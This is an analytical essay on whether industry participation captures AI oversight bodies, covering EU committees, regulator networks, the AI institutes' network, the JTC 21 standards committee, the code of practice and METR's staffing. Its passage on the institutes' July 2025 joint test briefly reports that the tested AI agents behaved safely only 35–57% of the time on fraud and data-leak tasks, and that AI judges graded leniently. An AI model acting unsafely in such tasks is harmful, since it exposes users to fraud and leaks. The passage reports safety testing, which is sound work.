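Committees seem to change how their members work far more often than they change their members' norms. The newcomers Lewis studied learned within their first terms when to press a point and when to let it go, and many delegates in Egeberg's work felt some attachment to the group. Evidence of deeper change comes from only a few cases, mainly Hooghe's young recruits, who held full-time jobs rather than committee seats, and a small group of diplomats in Johnston's work. These studies don't support an exact rate, because most could not distinguish delegates whose norms had changed from those chosen because they already held them.

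Committee norms can affect oversight even when members' beliefs stay the same. An official may think a draft safety rule is too weak but let it pass because they have learned that members don't force a vote. It is uncertain whether this happens often enough to change results. Häge (2007), in *Committee Decision-making in the Council of the European Union*, analysed 439 proposed EU laws to see when officials settled them without involving ministers. The voting rule and the European Parliament's involvement made a difference, but Häge found no effect of socialisation in the committees. However, he measured who made the decisions, not whether they were good.

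The European committees are made up of officials who each answer to a government, and the common interest that might win them over is one that the EU's treaties require its institutions to serve. AI bodies, including the committees that write technical standards, also have members from the companies that the rules will govern. An official who adopts the outlook of such a group may be adopting part of the companies' outlook, which is much closer to capture than to what Haas hoped for.

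Officials may be less easily persuaded by company delegates than by other officials, because they know what the company stands to gain and have less in common with its staff than with counterparts from another ministry. But two of Checkel's conditions for persuasion are met, since AI is a new subject on which few officials have settled views, and much of the discussion is confidential. Company staff also know the most about the systems under discussion. If AI committees work like the Commission's expert groups, where proven expertise counted for more than the size of a member's country, companies could have a large say in the result even if no official's loyalties changed.

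## Do networks of regulators make their members more independent?

A *regulatory network* is a standing group in which regulators from several countries work together. Joint work can make an agency more or less independent even if none of its officials changes their mind. For example, its staff may gain knowledge that the minister lacks, or allies abroad who back them against a powerful company. Most research on these networks covers European finance, energy and competition policy, but AI institutes have had their own network since 2024.

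### Allies abroad, less supervision at home

The American international lawyer Anne-Marie Slaughter made the best-known case for networks in her book *A New World Order* (2004). She observed that regulators increasingly dealt directly with their counterparts in other countries instead of going through foreign ministries. Their networks spread information that a single agency would struggle to gather. They also spread professional norms, because officials want the respect of foreign colleagues who understand the work. A regulator pressed by its government to go easy on a favourite national company can reply that its peers abroad would notice.

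Critics see the same direct contact as an escape from democratic control. Officials in these networks often deal with each other under minimal supervision by ministries, according to *Transnational bureaucratic politics* (2016), and their discussions are usually confidential. Critics also worry that if thirty regulators meet together, a company no longer has to lobby thirty governments one by one. Maggetti and Gilardi point out in *The policy-making structure of European regulatory networks* (2011) that business representatives often sit on the working groups of European networks.

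Whether a network of regulators helps a company depends on whether the company wants to block a strict standard or pass a weak one. Suppose a network has ten members, and the company has an independent 10% chance of having captured each one. If standards need unanimous agreement, there is a 65% chance that the company has captured at least one member who can block a strict standard. To pass a weak standard, it would need all ten. Even under majority voting it would need six, and the chance of that is about 1 in 7,000. Real regulators hear the same arguments from the same companies, so they are more likely to give way together than in this example. A blocked standard also does less harm if members can still set stricter rules at home.

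Working with foreign colleagues can also weaken a regulator's attachment to firms from its own country. In the joint teams that supervise Europe's largest banks, a smaller share of home-country officials was associated with higher risk weights. However, those teams made binding decisions, while most networks can only make recommendations.

### Do networks free agencies from their ministries?

A ministry that sends an agency to meetings in Brussels can't easily check what happens there. The agency comes back knowing more about the subject and which compromises the other countries would have accepted. In *The Differential Empowering Effects of Europeanization on the Autonomy of National Agencies*, Bach, Ruffing and Yesilkagit (2014) reasoned that this knowledge should give agencies more say when governments develop policy. They expected it to make little difference when agencies apply policy,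 because the EU mostly leaves that to each country and agencies are already fairly free to decide how to do it.

Surveys of senior managers covered 73 of Germany's 122 federal agencies and 219 of 621 Dutch ones. In both countries, agencies that were more involved in EU policymaking had more autonomy in developing policy, but no more in carrying it out. Germany has a long tradition of semi-independent agencies, while the Dutch created many of theirs from the 1990s, so the result doesn't seem to depend on one country's history.

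But each country was surveyed only once, the Netherlands in 2006 and Germany in 2008. Ministries may have sent the agencies they already trusted. Ruffing acknowledges in *How European Coordination Empowers National Agencies* that this kind of research could not settle what causes the link. The surveys also covered EU committees of all kinds, so they don't isolate the effect of regulatory networks.

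Danielsen and Yesilkagit (2014), in *The effects of European regulatory networks on the bureaucratic autonomy*, studied the European Competition Network, which links the authorities that enforce antitrust law. The network grew out of a reform that handed much of the European Commission's enforcement work to national authorities. Drawing on documents and 15 interviews in the Netherlands, Sweden and Norway (whose authority is not a full member), they argue that the network has built up strong norms of independence and that these make the authorities more autonomous.

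The effect varied by country. In Bach and colleagues' summary of the findings, the network sometimes just confirmed existing national arrangements, and sometimes an authority had more autonomy in its international work but less at home. Danielsen and Yesilkagit also warn that an agency may become independent of its ministry but dependent on the Commission, which has a strong hold over some networks. *Internal network structures as opportunity structures*, a later study of the same network, reports that scholars generally think European networks are better at raising regulators' independence than at producing common rules.

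These findings all concern independence from ministers. Gaining independence from a minister who passes on companies' complaints will probably make an agency more independent of industry too, but gaining it from a minister who wanted tough enforcement may make the agency more lenient. Bach and colleagues cite a case of the first kind from Abraham Newman's work, in which national privacy agencies pooled their expertise in a network and defied both their ministries and the Commission, which hesitated to regulate how organisations stored and used personal data. One case can't show which outcome is more common, and the surveys of German and Dutch agencies didn't compare how strictly they treated companies.

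### Who is at the centre?

Members don't all benefit equally from a network. According to LSE's *Network effects* (2020), which is based on interviews with 15 national competition authorities, a network's internal structure gives some regulators more access than others.

Maggetti and Gilardi measured the ties between regulators in the Committee of European Securities Regulators, whose 29 members regulated share and bond markets. For each pair, they added up the years between 2001 and 2010 that the two had sat together on the board, in permanent groups and in working groups. Two regulators that shared one group for three years and another for one year had a tie of 4. The regulators with the most and strongest ties were the most central.

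Regulators from countries with large financial industries tended to be more central in the network, though only among countries that had joined the EU in the previous 20 years. For a country that joined in 2007, an industry one standard deviation larger was associated with centrality 0.85 standard deviations higher. More central regulators had also gone further by 2006 in adopting a standard on enforcing accounting rules. Most of the others had caught up by 2010, so centrality seems to have affected how soon regulators adopted the standard more than whether they did.

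Maggetti and Gilardi think central regulators adopted the standard sooner because they had better communication and information, not because they had dictated it. But they suggest that newer members used the network to protect national interests. A country with a large financial industry may define its national interest much as the industry does. The study's data can't distinguish an expert regulator from an advocate for industry, because both would have reason to join many working groups. Adoption also doesn't show that a standard was any good, and Maggetti and Gilardi treat it as a minimum test of whether a network has any effect.

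David Bach and Abraham Newman emphasize power more in their 2010 study of how rules against insider trading (dealing in shares on confidential information) spread between countries. They argue that a regulator with a large market, such as the US Securities and Exchange Commission, can use a network to export its own policies to weaker members. The weaker regulators then adopt rules that their governments and peers had less say in choosing.

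Van der Heijden and Schalk (2020), in *Network relationships and standard adoption*, tried to separate this kind of power from peer influence. They studied a 2002 agreement among securities regulators to share information and help with each other's investigations, following 104 regulators until 2015 and treating bilateral agreements as evidence of direct contact. If peer influence drives adoption, a regulator should sign sooner when more of its partners have signed. If power drives it, the number of connections those partners have should matter too.

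They found that regulators were more likely to sign when their partners had signed, but that their partners' connections didn't matter. Between 2002 and 2007, a regulator whose partners had all signed was about 8 times as likely to sign at any given moment as one whose partners had not. For 2007 to 2011, the estimate was about 28 times, with a plausible range of about 2 to 350. There was no clear effect after 2011.

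Two features of the case limit what it shows. Every regulator in the sample had signed by 2016, so the study can explain when regulators signed but not why a regulator might never sign. The international body that ran the agreement had also threatened to make membership conditional on signing, which put pressure on all of them to sign. The result doesn't refute Bach and Newman, because having many connections is different from having a huge market. An agreement to share evidence probably meets less resistance than a rule that costs banks money.

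The agreement illustrates how a network could strengthen its members against industry. Signatories had to be formally independent at home and remove obstacles in secrecy laws, so a government that wanted its regulator to take part had a reason to grant that independence and change those laws.

### Did the banks write the Basel rules?

The usual example of an industry lobbying a network of regulators is the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, where central banks and supervisors agree how much capital banks should hold. Its standards have no legal force of their own, but governments around the world adopt them. In 2012 two political scientists published very different accounts of who influences the committee.

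Ranjit Lall argued that large international banks had shaped the 2004 Basel II agreement. The Basel Committee had wanted to keep total capital in the banking system roughly the same. The final rules let the biggest banks calculate their risks with their own models, and trials suggested that those banks would need less capital than before. Lall attributed this largely to timing. Big banks had the contacts and information to reach the committee while it was still choosing an approach, while smaller banks got involved after it had made the main choices.

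Kevin Young also found that bank lobbyists had plenty of access to the committee, but that it often rejected their requests. He therefore warned against treating access as evidence of capture.

Lall and Young could both be right because they measured different things. Lall compared the agreement with the committee's own aims and asked who gained from the differences, whereas Young looked at whether particular lobbying efforts succeeded. Suppose banks make ten requests, and the committee rejects eight that are worth €10 million a year each to them and accepts two that are worth €500 million a year each. The banks would lose 80% of their requests but still get 93% of the total value.

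Timing also makes the two methods give different results. Banks that influenced the first draft would have had less to ask for later, so their biggest successes might not appear among their requests. Some apparent successes might not be the banks' doing, if the committee had already decided to do what they asked.

The regulators may also have agreed with the banks without any lobbying. *Making Good Financial Regulation* (Pagliari, 2012) lists regulators' ideas and beliefs as a route to capture separate from the uneven participation of banks and other interested groups. In the book's foreword, Robert Jenkins, then on a Bank of England committee, recalls watching bankers go into Downing Street in 2008 to advise on a crisis they had largely caused, with almost no one else there to balance them. He writes that before the crisis some supervisors had come to see banks as "clients". A regulator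 who already thought big banks knew their own risks best would have favoured letting them use their own models anyway.

The German loan records fit part of Lall's account, since large banks' models did make their loans look safer than they were. The records don't show how the option to use such models got into the agreement. Drafts and correspondence from before the first public consultation would be better evidence of that, particularly if they recorded what the officials thought before the banks contacted them.

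### The AI institutes' network

The governments' AI institutes now have a network too, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. They started it in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and renamed it a year later at a meeting in San Diego. Britain's technology ministry, DSIT, said in *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* that the new name reflected long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. Britain became the network's coordinator.

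The members have run three joint tests. The first, in November 2024, was a pilot on Llama 3.1 405B, a model Meta had released for anyone to download, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. The second, published in February 2025, tested how well models followed safety rules in different languages. Singapore, Japan and Britain led it, according to *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources.

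The third, in July 2025, dealt with AI agents. The UK AI Security Institute's *International joint testing exercise* reports that Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. The institutes tested two models in nine languages, using roughly 1,500 tasks and 1,200 software tools. Two other models judged the results, and people checked their verdicts. In their best languages, one agent behaved safely about 57% of the time and the other about 35%. In an earlier exercise without agents, the best rates were around 99%. The judge models disagreed with the human checkers in roughly a quarter of cases and were usually more lenient.

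Britain led the other part, on cyberattacks, and ran the tests with the EU's AI Office and Australia. Between 13% and 40% of the tasks that the two models failed involved faults in the test computers. These faults could have made the models look less capable than they were, so finding them was useful to every institute that runs such tests.

These exercises put little pressure on developers, however. The institutes withheld the names of the models in the third test and said they cared more about method than results. The published lists of participants for the second and third tests also omit the United States, where most of the leading developers are based. Institutes learn how to test from this joint work, but it doesn't show whether ten governments would jointly defend a finding that embarrassed a company.

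Companies are not members, but they take part in the network's discussions. The American institute, CAISI, hosted members and industry representatives in San Diego in December 2025. In February 2026 the members published eight points of agreement and five open questions, and UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* says the questions came out of discussions with the AI industry. Some of the questions, such as how much information evaluators should publish, affect companies directly. Industry leaders attended again in Seoul in 2026, this time with civil society organisations, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

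The points of agreement are mostly about sound method, such as setting clear objectives, making tests repeatable and reporting uncertainty. None of the eight covers who should pay for an evaluation or whether a developer may block its publication.

### Does the European evidence carry over?

If the AI network works like the European ones, it should give institutes more influence over their governments' AI policy. If a company disputes an institute's result, the institute can point to a method that ten governments accept, which would make the result harder for a minister to dismiss. But European agencies had legal duties of their own, and their ministries couldn't easily follow what they did in Brussels. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) reports that the first institutes, in Britain, the United States and Japan, had no regulatory powers.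 The EU's AI Office does regulate, so it is the member most like the agencies in the European studies.

So far the American institute, CAISI, has shown little sign of becoming more independent of the Commerce Department. In *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, ties its part in the network to instructions from the commerce secretary and to America's AI Action Plan, and promises to "advocate for U.S. interests" there. NIST may just be more open about something every member does.

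The studies of European securities regulators and of insider trading suggest that countries with large AI industries will be at the centre of the network. There are early signs of this. NIST says that the February agreement reflects much of CAISI's work, including its draft guidance on automated tests. The network's first best-practice document, finished in 2026, builds mainly on a NIST publication. The guidance may be the best available, and an institute in Kenya or Australia may benefit from not having to write its own.

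But industry could also influence the network this way, without lobbying it. NIST says the experience CAISI brought to the San Diego meeting was gained "in close concert with industry and the scientific community". If companies helped shape the American approach before the other members saw it, an observer in San Diego would have missed that influence, much as someone counting requests to the Basel Committee might miss what happened before the first draft. Araujo and colleagues reported in 2024 that some analysts thought the institutes' closeness to industry was productive but might affect their impartiality.

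The network also can't protect a member from another member's government. In September 2026 Bloomberg reported that the Trump administration had told OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from Britain's institute until American authorities judged them secure. The administration reversed this in October, according to Reuters' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says*. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* reported that Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, credited a summit with King Charles that brought together ministers and technology executives. Asked whether the change would last, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

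An AI institute that tests foreign models by consent depends on both the developer and the developer's government. Dependence on the US government could make an institute less likely to criticise American companies, although there is no evidence that this has happened in Britain. European regulators rarely have this kind of dependence, because they have authority over the firms in their own markets.

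It isn't clear that anyone has measured how the network of AI institutes affects its members' independence, and two years is a short time to see an effect. Bach and colleagues wrote in 2014 that there was hardly any empirical work on such networks outside the EU. A study of AI institutes could compare members with an institute outside the network, as Danielsen and Yesilkagit did with Norway. It would need to measure pressure from ministers and from companies separately, since the European surveys covered only pressure from ministers. The best test would be a case in which two members examined the same model under its real name and one had reason to withhold its findings.

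## Who writes AI standards, and does taking part tilt them?

The AI institutes' agreements on testing are advice that a company can ignore. Technical standards also begin as advice, but the EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, gives some of them legal effect. Company employees sit on the committee that writes those standards, so some developers help draft rules they will later have to follow.

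### How a committee's text gains legal effect

The AI Act places duties on providers of "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. For example, a provider must reduce risks to an acceptable level and use representative data, but the Act doesn't specify how much risk is acceptable or how representative the data must be. Since 1985 the EU has left details like these to standards, mostly for the safety of products such as toys and medical devices.

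The European Commission started the process in May 2023 by requesting AI standards from CEN and CENELEC, two private organisations whose members are Europe's national standards bodies. Their joint AI committee, JTC 21, gives each standard to a working group, where experts from companies, universities and elsewhere contribute text and argue over it until they reach consensus. In standards work, consensus means that no important party keeps up its opposition on a substantial point, even if not everyone agrees.

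The draft then goes out for public enquiry. According to the *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) from the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC), anyone in a member country can comment at this stage, even if they don't belong to the national standards body. The experts work through the comments, and the national bodies vote.

The Commission checks the finished standard against the Act. If it is satisfied, it publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal. A company that follows the standard then has a *presumption of conformity*, meaning authorities presume that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. A company can comply in another way, but it then has to show that its own method is good enough. Most providers of high-risk systems will also assess themselves, so the standard will in practice set the rules for many of them.

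The law firm Arthur Cox reported in its bulletin *Horizon Scanner* (2026) in early December 2026 that the Commission had published the first such reference, to EN 18286, a standard on quality management. No one has to rely on it yet, because the EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, *Regulating AI Agents*, 2026).

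### Counting the seats on JTC 21

CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of JTC 21's members, and their code of conduct restricts participants from revealing who else takes part. For *Bias baked in* (2025), Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that opposes corporate lobbying, searched LinkedIn and other websites for people who said they belonged to the committee or whom others described as members. It found 143, of whom 54 worked for corporations and 24 for consultancies. The group also examined three national committees that publish their membership lists and help decide how their countries vote.

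| Committee | Members counted | Industry | Academics and researchers | Civil society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JTC 21 | 143 | 55%, including consultancies | 16%, including think tanks | 9% |
| France | Not given | More than half | 18% | 4% |
| United Kingdom | 89 | More than half | About 20% | 2 people |
| Netherlands | 52 | 30 people | Not given | Not given |

The JTC 21 row is the least reliable because nobody knows how counting the missing members would change it. The Commission told the campaigners that more than 200 experts took part, while *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, gives a figure above 300. If there are 300 members and the campaigners found 78 from companies and consultancies, the true corporate and consultancy share could be anywhere from 26% to 78%, depending on where the other 157 work. Neither extreme is likely.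 Corporate Europe Observatory sees no reason to think that some kinds of member were more likely than others to mention the committee online, but consultants who sell advice on AI rules have an obvious reason to advertise their membership.

The European Commission disputes this, though its account has changed. In January 2025 it told the campaigners that industry was still the majority. In a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, it cited an internal questionnaire from March 2025 in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. The results are on a platform that outsiders can't open, and the reply doesn't include the number of members who answered.

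Both statements could be accurate, since the committee may have changed or the two counts may have classified consultants differently. Excluding the 24 consultants from the industry count would cut industry's share of the 143 from 55% to 38%. Whether they count as industry depends on who pays them, and they don't have to declare that publicly.

Seats are also a poor guide to who does the work. An officer on one national committee told the campaigners that about twenty people there followed the work, and at most five wrote the text. Large companies can afford to have staff among those five. They can also join the national body of every country where they have a branch, so one employer's staff may sit in several delegations. One expert described seeing people from seven countries raise their hands to make much the same point, and realising that they all had the same line manager.

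Microsoft employees regularly led at least three national delegations, and the company co-hosted the committee's plenary meeting in Dublin in February 2024. A head of delegation must present the position agreed at home, but one expert said they could still exert influence through how they presented it: "You can abstain in a way that gets everyone else to object." These accounts come from interviews with more than ten people, many of them anonymous or from organisations that campaign for stronger rules. They are good evidence of participants' worries but weaker evidence of how often such things happen.

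Four organisations receive EU money to represent small businesses, consumers, workers and the environment. The annual grants range from about €366,000 for ETUC to €1.65 million for Small Business Standards, and must cover all their standards work, not just AI. Some have real responsibility. Small Business Standards convenes the working group that is drafting the standards on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment, and ETUC has chaired a task group on inclusiveness since 2023. But none of the four can vote, so their role is much weaker than it would be under tripartism.

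Outsiders can't check much of this, because the committee's agendas, minutes and working drafts are confidential. The European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, a letter of April 2026, noted that the EU's top court had ruled that the public must have access to finished standards but had taken no position on minutes or lists of participants. The Commission argues that a draft isn't part of EU law until the Official Journal refers to it, and that releasing the preparatory papers would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, which get part of their income from selling standards. The Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, has now asked the Commission to be more open about how AI standards are developed (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

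### The standard that large companies wanted

A majority of seats gives industry an opportunity to influence a standard. Checking whether industry used that opportunity requires comparing what companies asked for with what the committee produced. A rough comparison is possible for EN 18286, the quality management standard.

An international standard on managing AI, ISO/IEC 42001, already existed. Corporate Europe Observatory's sources say large technology companies dominate the global committee behind it even more than they dominate JTC 21. A Microsoft employee had edited the international standard and was also JTC 21's editor for the European one. An expert who sat on both committees said there was "a big push from the US, from Big Tech" to adopt the international text in Europe.

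Adopting the international standard would have saved companies work, since many operate worldwide and would rather follow one standard than two. It would also have changed the meaning of the law. Sebastian Hallensleben, who chaired JTC 21, objected that the international standard covers an organisation and its processes, while the AI Act covers products. The standard also defines risk as a possible effect on the organisation, while the Act defines it as possible harm to people's health, safety or fundamental rights. Under the standard's definition, a company that finds its recruitment software rejects qualified women more often than qualified men might weigh the cost of a lawsuit against the cost of a delayed launch and decide to go ahead. Under the Act's definition, the harm to the applicants is itself the risk the company has to reduce.

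The Commission ruled that ISO/IEC 42001 could not satisfy the Act. JTC 21 agreed to go through the international text line by line, keeping what fitted and departing from it elsewhere. The result was a separate European standard, so on this question, at least, the best-resourced participants did not get their first choice.

Companies may still have gained from the dispute, which delayed work on quality management by more than a year. Some of the people the campaigners interviewed suspected that large companies wanted the delay. Nobody has shown that, and long arguments are normal in committees that work by consensus, but a company that dislikes a rule benefits if it arrives late, whatever the reason. Companies may also have kept much of the original text. In late 2024, more than a third of the standards under development in JTC 21 were highly similar to international ones, and six of the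 seven international standards with a listed editor had an editor from a company. It is hard to know how much of the companies' approach survived the line-by-line review without a published comparison of the international text, the drafts and EN 18286.

Research on European committees found that members often adapt their behaviour but seldom their norms. Even members who keep their independence, though, can end up editing a company's approach if the committee starts from that company's document. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, who took part in standards work for years, said that drafting often begins with an empty page and a call for contributions, and that those who already have an internal policy can set the framing.

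Seven Commission officials attend the JTC 21 committee as observers. They have no vote and do not draft, but they explain the law to the experts and point out problems early. Five of them come from the unit that supervises the Act's implementation. That unit will also help assess the finished standards, because the Commission decided to do the assessment itself instead of hiring outside consultants as it had before. These officials will therefore help judge texts they have followed for years and need urgently.

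The Commission's officials haven't been lenient so far, though there is a case for expecting them to be. The Commission ruled out the international standard, and in February 2025 about a dozen of its officials reviewed every draft and found problems with the level of detail, structure and scope. An official who had never taken part might have found it harder to see that two documents used the word "risk" for different things. The Commission's officials also have a power that METR lacks at Anthropic, because a standard has no legal effect unless the Commission accepts it.

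### Should companies draft the rules at all?

The Commission defends industry's role on the grounds that turning a legal duty into a technical specification takes people who know how the systems work, and that companies are the standards' main users. The Commission's own expert groups require members to declare that they have no conflict of interest. Applying the same rule to JTC 21 would exclude anyone who works for an AI provider, and much of the technical knowledge with them.

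The strongest part of this argument is probably the need for workable tests. Under the Commission's checklist for standards, tests should be reproducible and requirements should leave no room for arbitrary choices. An outsider could easily write a strict-sounding requirement that no laboratory could test, such as "the system must be free of bias". The engineer who would have to run the test is more likely to notice the problem, but also knows which tests the company's products already pass.

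Others could supply some of this expertise. Paskov, Berglund and colleagues (2024) proposed in *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* that a vetted group of independent researchers should maintain the standards for testing general-purpose AI models in the EU. Their proposal still relied on developers making commitments to support the group's work, so companies would no longer write the standards, but the group would still depend on their cooperation.

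Speed is a weaker argument than it sounds. Three and a half years passed between the Commission's request and the first published reference. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announced exceptional measures to finish the rest sooner, and the committee later set strict time limits for dealing with comments. These may well be necessary, but they favour participants with enough staff to read everything quickly.

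In October 2026 the Commission proposed a wider reform. The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* reported that it would cut the average time for a European standard from six years to four, require wider participation, and clarify when the Commission may use "common specifications", a substitute for standards that aren't ready. Industry associations had already objected to an earlier plan for these substitutes in their *Joint statement Common Specifications*, which warned of a "parallel structure" that would undermine an "industry-led" system. The objection makes sense from their side, because a committee loses more by stalling if the Commission can write the text itself.

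Industry is also less united than the seat counts imply. In *Making digital regulation work*, Kilian, Jäck and Ebel (2025) complain that participation and influence on the standards committees are unbalanced, much as the campaigners do. Kilian sits on the board of the German AI association and runs an AI testing company, and Jäck works for a venture capital firm's policy institute. They worry that standards will become a barrier to start-ups, which is close to the kind of capture Stigler described. A small firm with one compliance officer and a civil rights group with one volunteer have the same trouble keeping up with a committee that meets constantly.

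### The code of practice

Companies that make general-purpose models, such as the models behind ChatGPT and Claude, have separate duties under the EU AI Act. Standards for these duties were years away, so the EU spelled out the duties in a code of practice. The code is voluntary, but companies that sign and follow it can use it to show that they comply with the law.

Independent chairs, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the former member of the European Parliament Marietje Schaake, led the drafting. Almost 1,000 organisations and individuals expressed interest in taking part, and the Commission received 430 submissions at the start. Developers also had a series of workshops with the chairs and vice-chairs, which other stakeholders did not attend. Corporate Europe Observatory concluded in January 2025 that the process was at least as friendly to industry as the standards committees.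 Only early drafts existed then, so it could judge the access companies had but not how that access affected the final text.

The Commission published the final code in July 2025. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Meta would have had little reason to refuse if the code had contained only what developers already wanted. The code could still have become weaker during drafting, since even a milder text can burden a company.

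Critics think the code did become milder. Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, repeat the claim that the drafters diluted it at each stage until protections for human rights were optional. They rely on an earlier account and did not compare the drafts themselves. Even if that account is right, the text may have weakened because the chairs concluded that the Act did not support some of the early demands, or because governments pressed for a lighter code. To connect a change to the companies, a researcher would need to show that they asked for it, that others did not, and that it appeared after a workshop. The drafts are public, but most of what companies said in the workshops is not.

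Signing the code also brings continuing contact with the regulator. The Commission's AI Office, which will enforce the duties the code describes, set up a task force, open only to signatories, to discuss how to apply it. This gives developers a reason to sign, but it also means the office will hear about practical difficulties most often from the companies that have them. The general worry about repeated dealings applies more directly here than to JTC 21, because the same few companies will meet the same office year after year.

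### The American consortium and the developers' own forum

The United States relies more on voluntary guidance. In February 2024 NIST launched a consortium to help it develop guidance on testing and safety. More than 200 organisations initially joined, including the leading developers, universities and civil society groups. Members contribute to the guidance but don't vote on the text, and NIST publishes it under its own name.

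Researchers can look up who belonged to the consortium, which they can't do for JTC 21, but a list of 200 names doesn't show how much work each member did. A developer that lends NIST three engineers and a university that attends one webinar each count as one member. Companies can therefore have a lot of influence on a body where they are a small minority, and less than expected on one where they are the majority.

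The Frontier Model Forum has no members from outside the industry to balance the developers. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. It shares information among its members and publishes reports on how to test advanced models and manage their risks. The reports are not binding, and it is useful for competitors to agree on good safety practice. But the Forum's work can also influence official definitions. A government committee that needs to define a "dangerous capability" is likely to look first at existing definitions, and the developers' may be the most detailed one available.

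No study appears to trace wording from the consortium or the Forum into official standards. Such a study would be feasible, because both publish dated documents. If a phrase appeared in a Forum report one year and in a government guideline the next, with no earlier source, that would be reasonable evidence that the government took it from the Forum, but not that the phrase was a bad one.

### What researchers have found about capture in AI

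Three recent studies look at industry influence on AI policy more widely. None measures how much companies have changed a rule, but they help show where to look for that influence.

For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues held 17 interviews with AI policy experts in January and February 2024. The interviewees came from government, universities, think tanks and advocacy groups, mostly in the United States, and none worked for a company that develops general-purpose AI. Wei and colleagues showed them a table of ways industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most.

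| Channel | Interviews that named it, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 |
| Advocacy, such as lobbying | 13 |
| Influence over academic research | 10 |
| Managing the information officials receive | 9 |
| Cultural capture through status | 7 |
| Influence over the media | 7 |

Kwak's other two cultural channels, shared identity and personal relationships, were not among those interviewees named most often. They may matter less, or they may be harder to see, since an expert at a think tank can observe an official's deference to a famous company more easily than a friendship. The counts show how many experts thought a channel was relevant after seeing it on a list. They don't measure the share of officials who are culturally captured.

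Most of the interviewees did not think that American AI policy was captured at the time, although many were concerned about how much influence industry had. They mostly feared weak rules, or no rules, more than the strict licensing that Stigler's theory predicts. They also named 14 goals that AI regulation should serve. This makes capture hard to diagnose, because Carpenter and Moss's test requires an account of the public interest, and these experts would not have agreed on one. Wei and colleagues add that some accusations of capture come from companies with interests of their own.

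Birhane and colleagues drew up a list of 27 mechanisms from earlier research and reporting, then read 100 news articles, 75 from Reuters, and marked each passage where a mechanism appeared. They found 249 instances. The most frequent kinds were attempts to shape public debate and what they call "elusion of law", meaning breaches or contentious interpretations of existing laws, such as those on privacy and copyright. The argument that regulation stifles innovation was among the most common justifications.

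The study explicitly does not try to measure how much capture occurs. News articles would be a poor basis for that anyway, because journalists write about lawsuits and public campaigns far more often than about working groups. If companies influenced AI rules mainly through standards drafts, this method would largely miss it. The category of elusion also covers conduct that many scholars wouldn't call capture, since a company can break a privacy law without influencing the privacy regulator.

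The third study has the best records. American agencies normally have to invite written comments on a planned rule, and anyone can read them. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, collected 2,664 substantial comments on 40 proposed rules and requests for information about AI, and used language models to extract the sources each comment cited. They were looking for *information capture*, in which companies gain control of a decision by flooding the agency with technical material.

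The study found little sign of it. Among comments of the same length, those from businesses cited less evidence than the others, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and more law. But citations are an imperfect measure of information. A developer's most valuable evidence may be its own experience of running a model, which it can describe without citing anything and which the agency has no independent way to check. The study also covers only the comments agencies received, not what they did with them.

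Research on American rules in general suggests that the second step matters. Tran and colleagues cite work by the political scientist Susan Webb Yackee and others, who found that well-resourced commenters, especially businesses, have disproportionate influence on final rules. They also cite an analysis of 854 rules from 2017 to 2023, in which about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often mention a company's comment to show a court that they considered it, and then reject it, so counting mentions would overestimate the company's influence.

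Companies may also exert influence privately. A company that has already explained its view to officials in a consortium or workshop has less need to write a heavily referenced comment, so business could have strong influence there despite its weak showing in the public record. Testing this for JTC 21 would require the data that Tran and colleagues had for American agencies: the drafts, the comments and the employers of the people who made them. CEN and CENELEC hold the drafts and comments, but even their own membership list records only which national body appointed each expert, not who employs them.

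## Did AI overseers and developers share an outlook before they worked together?

Outsiders can't look up who employs the experts on JTC 21, but METR names its staff on its website, and many of their earlier jobs are public knowledge. Those jobs may help show whether evaluators were drawn from people who already shared developers' outlook. If evaluators and developers agreed before they worked together, joint work did not create the agreement, and rotating evaluators would do little to end it, because the replacements would come from the same pool.

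### A small pool of people

Beth Barnes, METR's founder and chief executive, had worked at DeepMind and OpenAI. Paul Christiano, who ran the Alignment Research Center when METR was still a team there, had also worked at OpenAI. Xataka's *Qué es y quién está detrás de METR* reported in September 2026 that Joe Benton had just joined METR from Anthropic and that Josh Engels had come from Google DeepMind. Ryan Greenblatt, who helped METR analyse the Hugging Face records while at Redwood, now works at METR. Rajiv Dattani, formerly METR's chief operating officer and now on its board, came from outside AI companies and safety groups. He had been a partner at the consulting firm McKinsey, according to METR's staff page *Rajiv Dattani*.

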